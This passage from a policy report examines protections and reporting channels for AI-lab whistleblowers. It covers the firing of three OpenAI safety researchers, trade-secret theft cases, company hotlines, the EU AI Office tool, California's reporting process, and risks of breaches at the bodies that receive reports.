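- Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI reasoning understandable to the people who monitor it. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He said OpenAI told him that it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".
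- Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which she could still see because of an error by OpenAI's IT staff, and had reported it within minutes.

*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, includes both Korbak's account and OpenAI's denial. Both could be partly true. A researcher may have permission to talk to an evaluator and still send it something that the company's rules forbid. Outsiders who haven't seen the messages can't tell whether they contained a summary of a test, a method or nothing sensitive.

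The timing of the firings was awkward for OpenAI. On September 12, Altman had said that giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" was a great idea. Later that month, OpenAI's president signed a White House accord in which companies committed to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) points out that the firings came two days after the signing. The article supports whistleblowers and treats the firings as proof that companies share only what they want to. A company could reasonably answer that inviting an evaluator in does not give every employee the right to choose what the evaluator sees.

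### Whether any law would have covered the three

American law would probably not have protected their contact with METR, even if they were reporting a real danger. METR is a private organisation, and SB 53, California's general statute, the federal trade secret immunity and S. 1792 do not include outside evaluators among the recipients they list.

European law is slightly more permissive, because a company may appoint an outside body to run its internal reporting channel, and reporting to that body counts as reporting to the company. But an evaluator that a company brings in to investigate an incident does not get this role automatically.

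The researchers would have a stronger claim if they had raised a danger with their managers and could show that OpenAI fired them for it. SB 53 can protect such internal reports, and the three probably qualified as employees responsible for safety risks. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its corporate interests. OpenAI denies this, and it is unclear whether any of the three researchers had made a report that met SB 53's conditions.

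Korbak mainly argues that he was doing his job, not blowing the whistle. Whistleblower law offers little protection to an employee whose manager changes their mind about what the job includes. California employers can dismiss most staff for any reason that no law or contract forbids. None of the three appears to have filed a public lawsuit by early December 2026.

### What the disclosures contained

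| Disclosure | Who received it | Most sensitive content on record | Level of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit agreements, May 2024 | Vox and its readers | Contract terms | No capability details |
| SEC complaint, July 2024 | The SEC, then the press | Contract terms | No capability details |
| Aschenbrenner's planning document | Three outside researchers | A planning date for AGI, by his account | No capability details, by his account |
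| Saunders's testimony, September 2024 | The Senate and the public | Past flaws that exposed model weights to theft | That a danger existed |
| Coxon's posts, September 2026 | The public | What AI developers believe about the risk | That a danger exists |
| Alleged sharing by the three researchers, 2026 | METR and perhaps other safety organisations | Unknown and disputed | Unknown |

None of these disclosures is known to have given anyone a hazardous method or a copy of a model, and no company has publicly documented harm from one. This is encouraging, but half a dozen cases are too few to rule out a rare disaster. The public record is also missing important evidence. If an employee sends test results to California's Attorney General and officials keep them secure, nobody else hears about it. A company that suffers a damaging leak may prefer to keep it quiet.

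These insiders also spoke when the law gave them little protection, and fear of a lawsuit may have made them careful. Critics worry that a stronger law might embolden less careful people. No AI employee in the United States has yet spoken under a law that protects public disclosure, so this worry remains untested.

### Secrets lost to theft

Outsiders and employees who were not whistleblowing have taken more information than whistleblowers have disclosed. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and stolen details about the design of its technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds its models. OpenAI told its staff and board about the breach but not the public.

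The clearest case involving an employee is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. Starting in 2022, Ding uploaded more than a thousand confidential files about the chips, machines and software that Google uses to train large AI models to a personal account, while secretly working with two technology companies in China. To avoid detection, he copied material into a notes application on his work laptop and converted it to PDF files. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

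Ding's lawyers argued that the files were not trade secrets, because Google had let thousands of employees open them. They did not present him as a whistleblower, and the federal immunity would not have protected him anyway, since he had not sent the files to an official or a lawyer to report a crime.

A lawsuit from August 2025 comes closer to LawAI's worry about poaching. Elon Musk's company xAI accused a former engineer, Xuechen Li, of copying confidential files before leaving for a job at OpenAI. He does not appear to have claimed he was reporting a danger. xAI could sue him under existing trade secret law, and SB 53 would not have blocked the suit, because a rival company is not an authorised recipient of disclosures.

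In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, with bugging an executive conference room. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found an encrypted recorder in a USB port behind a television. Executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research and the capabilities of OpenAI's technology. A recorder there could have picked up much more than any of the whistleblowers is known to have disclosed, with no filtering of dangerous details.

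Prosecutors also allege that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential documents (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). They claim he was in frequent contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for an AI venture (ABC News, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room*). But they have not said what he meant to do with the recordings, and the charge is illegal interception, not espionage or theft of trade secrets.

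The case for espionage looked weaker by late November. In a motion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), the defence said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that the engineer was stealing trade secrets. On November 24 a judge agreed to release him on a $1 million bond. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* quotes the judge as saying, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now."

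Alfozan has not been convicted, and his lawyers could still offer an innocent explanation. In the arguments reported so far, they have not claimed that he was collecting evidence of wrongdoing. That defense would be difficult even if Congress passed S. 1792, because the bill protects only lawful acts of providing information and he is charged with secretly recording other people's conversations.

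## How reporting channels handle confidential information

Most American whistleblower laws and bills protect AI lab employees only when they report to managers or the authorities. This restriction keeps secrets from spreading only if the recipients store them safely and employees trust those recipients enough not to go to a journalist instead.

### Company hotlines

A report that stays inside the company is the least likely to leak, because the people who read it may already know the secret. OpenAI has published the most comprehensive reporting policy of any frontier AI company, according to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI insiders.

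OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lets employees, interns and outside workers report any good-faith concern that the company's technology might cause harm, even if nobody has broken a rule. They can report anonymously through a hotline called the Integrity Line, and the compliance team can use it to ask them follow-up questions. OpenAI promises to share their reports only with people who need to know.

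OpenAI's policy treats leaks to the media as misconduct, and taking documents out of the company's computer systems as theft "unless protected by law". But it allows staff to go to any government authority, including Congress, without telling the company first. That permission does not extend to private evaluators such as METR.

Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. It covers suspected violations of the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Other misconduct falls under policies that Anthropic had not published. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that anonymous reports go through an outside hotline provider, NAVEX, to the executive in charge of the framework. Reports about that executive go to Anthropic's president. Outside evaluators can apparently use the channel too, which would let them report a danger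 without sending anything to a third party.

For Google DeepMind and xAI, the best evidence is what they told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The table combines the answers in the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) with the published policies.

| Company | Who can report | What they can report | Anonymous reports | Reports to regulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
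| OpenAI | Employees and contractors | Violations of law or its safety framework, and other safety concerns | Yes, with technical safeguards | Protected |
| Anthropic | Employees, board members and apparently evaluators | The same, plus misleading statements about capabilities | Yes, with technical safeguards | Protected |
| Google DeepMind | Current and former staff, contractors, research partners, suppliers | The same as Anthropic | Yes, with technical safeguards | Protected |
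| xAI | Unclear | Violations of law | Yes, but no technical safeguards specified | Protected |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also said that their confidentiality clauses limit public disclosure but not reports to regulators. Outsiders can't check many of these answers. In January 2026 AIWI found that xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had still not published their whistleblowing policies, although Google has a public code of conduct. When AIWI campaigned for companies to publish their policies, one company, which The Information did not name, sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

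SB 53 now requires large developers to give their safety staff an anonymous way to report catastrophic risks and violations of the law. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), the company must update the employee every month on its investigation and response. It must also give a quarterly summary of reports and responses to its officers and directors, except any the employee has accused. AIWI noted that OpenAI does not promise the monthly updates or quarterly summaries in its policy, though it may provide them in practice.

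The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that employees need only a good-faith belief to use this process, but need "reasonable cause" for that belief to be protected from retaliation. An employee who reports a sincere hunch and is then identified may have no claim under SB 53.

### The EU AI Office's reporting tool

The European Commission's AI Office opened a dedicated channel in November 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page and Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, describe how it works:

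1. An employee, contractor, shareholder or board member of an AI provider describes a suspected breach of the AI Act, in any official EU language. They don't have to give a name.
2. They attach any supporting documents and send the report through a secure inbox.
3. They log back in to follow its progress and to answer the office's questions, still anonymously.

The inbox can protect secrets as well as identities, because an employee can first report that a worrying test result exists and send the scores only if the office asks for them. However, the Commission invites supporting documents on its page without warning people to leave out hazardous material. Employees also have to choose the right form, because the office's separate complaints tool requires a name and contact details, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* page.

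The EU treaties forbid the office's staff to disclose professional secrets, even after they leave their jobs. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, including source code. It also requires authorities to request only the data they strictly need, secure it, and delete it once they no longer need it. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025), the Commission promises "the highest level" of confidentiality for the tool. The Commission does not appear to have published an independent test of the tool's security.

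### California's attorney general and federal agencies

California has no equivalent tool for AI. Its attorney general runs a general whistleblower hotline, whose staff refer each report to the government body that should investigate it. Section 1102.7 of the state's Labor Code requires officials to keep the information, including the names of the caller and the employer, confidential during their initial review.

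Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the attorney general may pass a whistleblower report on to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, but the law does not say when they must withhold a report. From 2027 the attorney general will also publish an anonymized yearly summary, as PolicyRisk notes. Because there are so few frontier developers, the attorney general will have to word it carefully to avoid identifying one.

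SB 53 is stricter about some information that companies submit. When companies report on risks from using their models internally, the state's Office of Emergency Services must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. That clause doesn't mention employees' reports to the attorney general, which could contain the same test results. Extending the clause to those reports would be an easy improvement.

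In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) argued for a secure hotline or office dedicated to AI disclosures. They work at the Institute for Law & AI but were giving their own views. They wrote that such an office would reassure companies about their secrets and give employees more reason to think someone would act on a report. Without one, they expected no clear chain of command for sharing sensitive information with the people who need it. This is a good argument for having one trained team, provided the team is competent.

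California's technical capacity is still developing. LawAI wants both the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services to have access to AI specialists, and it points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger breaks no law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) likewise concludes that the state must strengthen its ability to evaluate AI. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the paper, has since moved to the Office of Emergency Services, so the state is at least hiring people who know the subject.

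SB 53 protects reports to "a federal authority", but Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* points out that the law doesn't specify which agencies count, or whether a member of Congress does. LawAI found no federal body with established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks.

The SEC has a well-developed tip program. An employee can submit a form online and remain anonymous, although an anonymous tipster needs a lawyer to qualify for a reward. The law generally bars the SEC from revealing information that could identify the employee. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) reports that the agency created a Cyber and Emerging Technologies Unit in February 2025. Because the SEC enforces securities law, it could investigate a company that misled investors about a dangerous test result, but it has no general power to deal with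 the danger itself.

### Getting advice without revealing secrets

An employee may want to know whether a concern is serious before reporting it, but asking an outside expert directly could reveal a secret. AIWI designed a service to avoid this risk, which it describes in *Third Opinion*.

The employee writes a question that leaves out confidential information and anything that would identify the company. They submit it through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. AIWI's staff help the employee reword the question. The staff also find independent experts and pass their answers back. The experts must agree to keep the exchange confidential, and AIWI deletes the conversation after 21 days of inactivity.

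In AIWI's example, an employee called Tom worries that his company doesn't publish its safety tests and asks whether it should. AIWI helps him turn this into a question about how any lab should decide whether to publish, so the experts never learn what his company does. An employee with a worrying result on a pathogen test could similarly ask what score should make a company delay a release.

The method works less well for unusual concerns. If only one or two labs could have discovered something, an expert might guess which lab the question came from, and the question might reveal that a new technique exists. AIWI tells users to imagine a knowledgeable colleague reading their question. It admits that it can't guarantee anonymity, and it lets experts use what they learn from a question in their research.

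An employee whose question can't be answered without revealing secrets needs a lawyer. AIWI refers people to groups such as Psst, the Signals Network and the Government Accountability Project, which can arrange free legal help. Legal privilege protects the conversation, and federal trade secret immunity can cover what the employee reveals. Employees can therefore share confidential details much more safely with these groups than with an expert or a journalist.

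### Whether employees trust the channels

On The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, Koch described early results from AIWI's anonymous survey of employees at frontier AI companies. He said 55% of respondents did not know about a reporting policy their company claimed to have. About half had little confidence in their ability to judge risks. More than 90% could not name an organization that supports whistleblowers, and none was confident that the government would understand a concern or act on it.

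These numbers are only a rough guide. AIWI does not appear to have published how many people answered, and it recruited some of them through its own network, which probably attracted people already interested in whistleblowing. The survey also predates SB 53's reporting process and the EU tool. AIWI has since begun a new survey with Coventry University but does not appear to have published its results.

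Some employees who know about the official channels still avoid them. One respondent quoted in AIWI's *AI Companies* expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation". A former insider said managers automatically found out when someone took training on how to report.

The fear of retaliation has some basis. AIWI says that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had reported internally first. That figure overstates the risk of reporting internally, because about three quarters of successful SEC whistleblowers also started internally, and a company can't punish someone it doesn't know about. Even so, internal channels may be the riskiest for employees, though they expose the fewest secrets, and the National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, advises insiders to generally avoid them.

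AIWI counted sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised AI safety concerns anonymously through journalists. It's hard to know how many of these insiders would have used a better official channel, but closing off the press as a legal route has not stopped people from using it.

In their July 2026 best practice guide, Ganz and Koch recommend that a company's board run the internal reporting channel, independently of executives and the legal department. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's published policy clearly meets this standard. Ganz and Koch also want authorities to acknowledge reports by a fixed deadline, give the employee substantive feedback, and publish figures on outcomes. They argue that people mostly stay silent because they expect nothing to happen.

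### What classified whistleblowing shows

American intelligence agencies have long had employees who can't describe a problem without revealing a secret. Under a 1998 law, an intelligence employee can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, an internal watchdog with security clearance. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the concern is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. An employee who wants to contact the committees directly must first get instructions for doing so securely.

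The whistleblower who filed the 2019 complaint about President Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president put the main allegations in an unclassified letter and the more sensitive details in a classified attachment. AI employees could similarly describe the danger and the test scores in the main report and put any method in a separate file that only a few specialists can open.

The same case shows that a secure channel can still fail if an official can hold back the report. The inspector general found the complaint credible, but the acting Director of National Intelligence withheld it from Congress until late September, after newspapers had reported that it existed.

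At an intelligence agency, the government owns the classified information, decides how sensitive it is, and vets the people who handle it. A private AI company decides for itself what is confidential, and may have a commercial reason to exaggerate how sensitive it is. Nuclear weapons design is a closer match for AI, because American law can treat it as secret even when a private company produces it. No similar system covers AI capability details in general, so a state investigator who receives the prompts that produced a bioweapon result may have neither a security clearance nor a secure room to read them in.

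### When recipients get hacked

Critics are right that every new recipient gives attackers another target. A central office would also hold secrets from many companies at once, and governments have lost this kind of material before:

- In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency disclosed that hackers had broken into its systems. Pfizer and BioNTech, and separately Moderna, said the attackers had accessed documents about their COVID-19 vaccines. Some of the stolen files later appeared online.
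- The SEC revealed in 2017 that hackers had entered its company filing system the year before. Prosecutors later said that traders had used the stolen earnings reports to make millions of dollars.
- In 2022 the California Department of Justice, which the attorney general runs, accidentally exposed personal data on about 192,000 people who had applied for concealed-carry gun permits.

Two of these systems belonged to institutions that would receive AI reports, and the others belonged to similar institutions, though none was a whistleblower hotline. The vaccine breach is the closest parallel because one attack reached confidential documents from rival companies.

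Outside vendors could add to the problem. The name Integrity Line appears in the web address of OpenAI's hotline and in the one that Latvia's central bank gives for the EU tool. The two may use the same supplier, though neither has confirmed this. If they do, a flaw in the supplier's product could expose reports made to a company as well as those made to its regulator.

Thieves who stole test scores from a reporting office would learn which models were dangerous and perhaps who had complained. The theft of jailbreak prompts or pathogen instructions would be much worse, so the office should avoid collecting them or keep them offline.

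In January 2021, American federal courts announced that hackers had apparently compromised their electronic filing system, which holds sealed documents, including any in which whistleblowers disclose trade secrets. The courts began accepting the most sensitive documents only on paper or on a secure device such as a thumb drive, and storing them on a stand-alone computer system.
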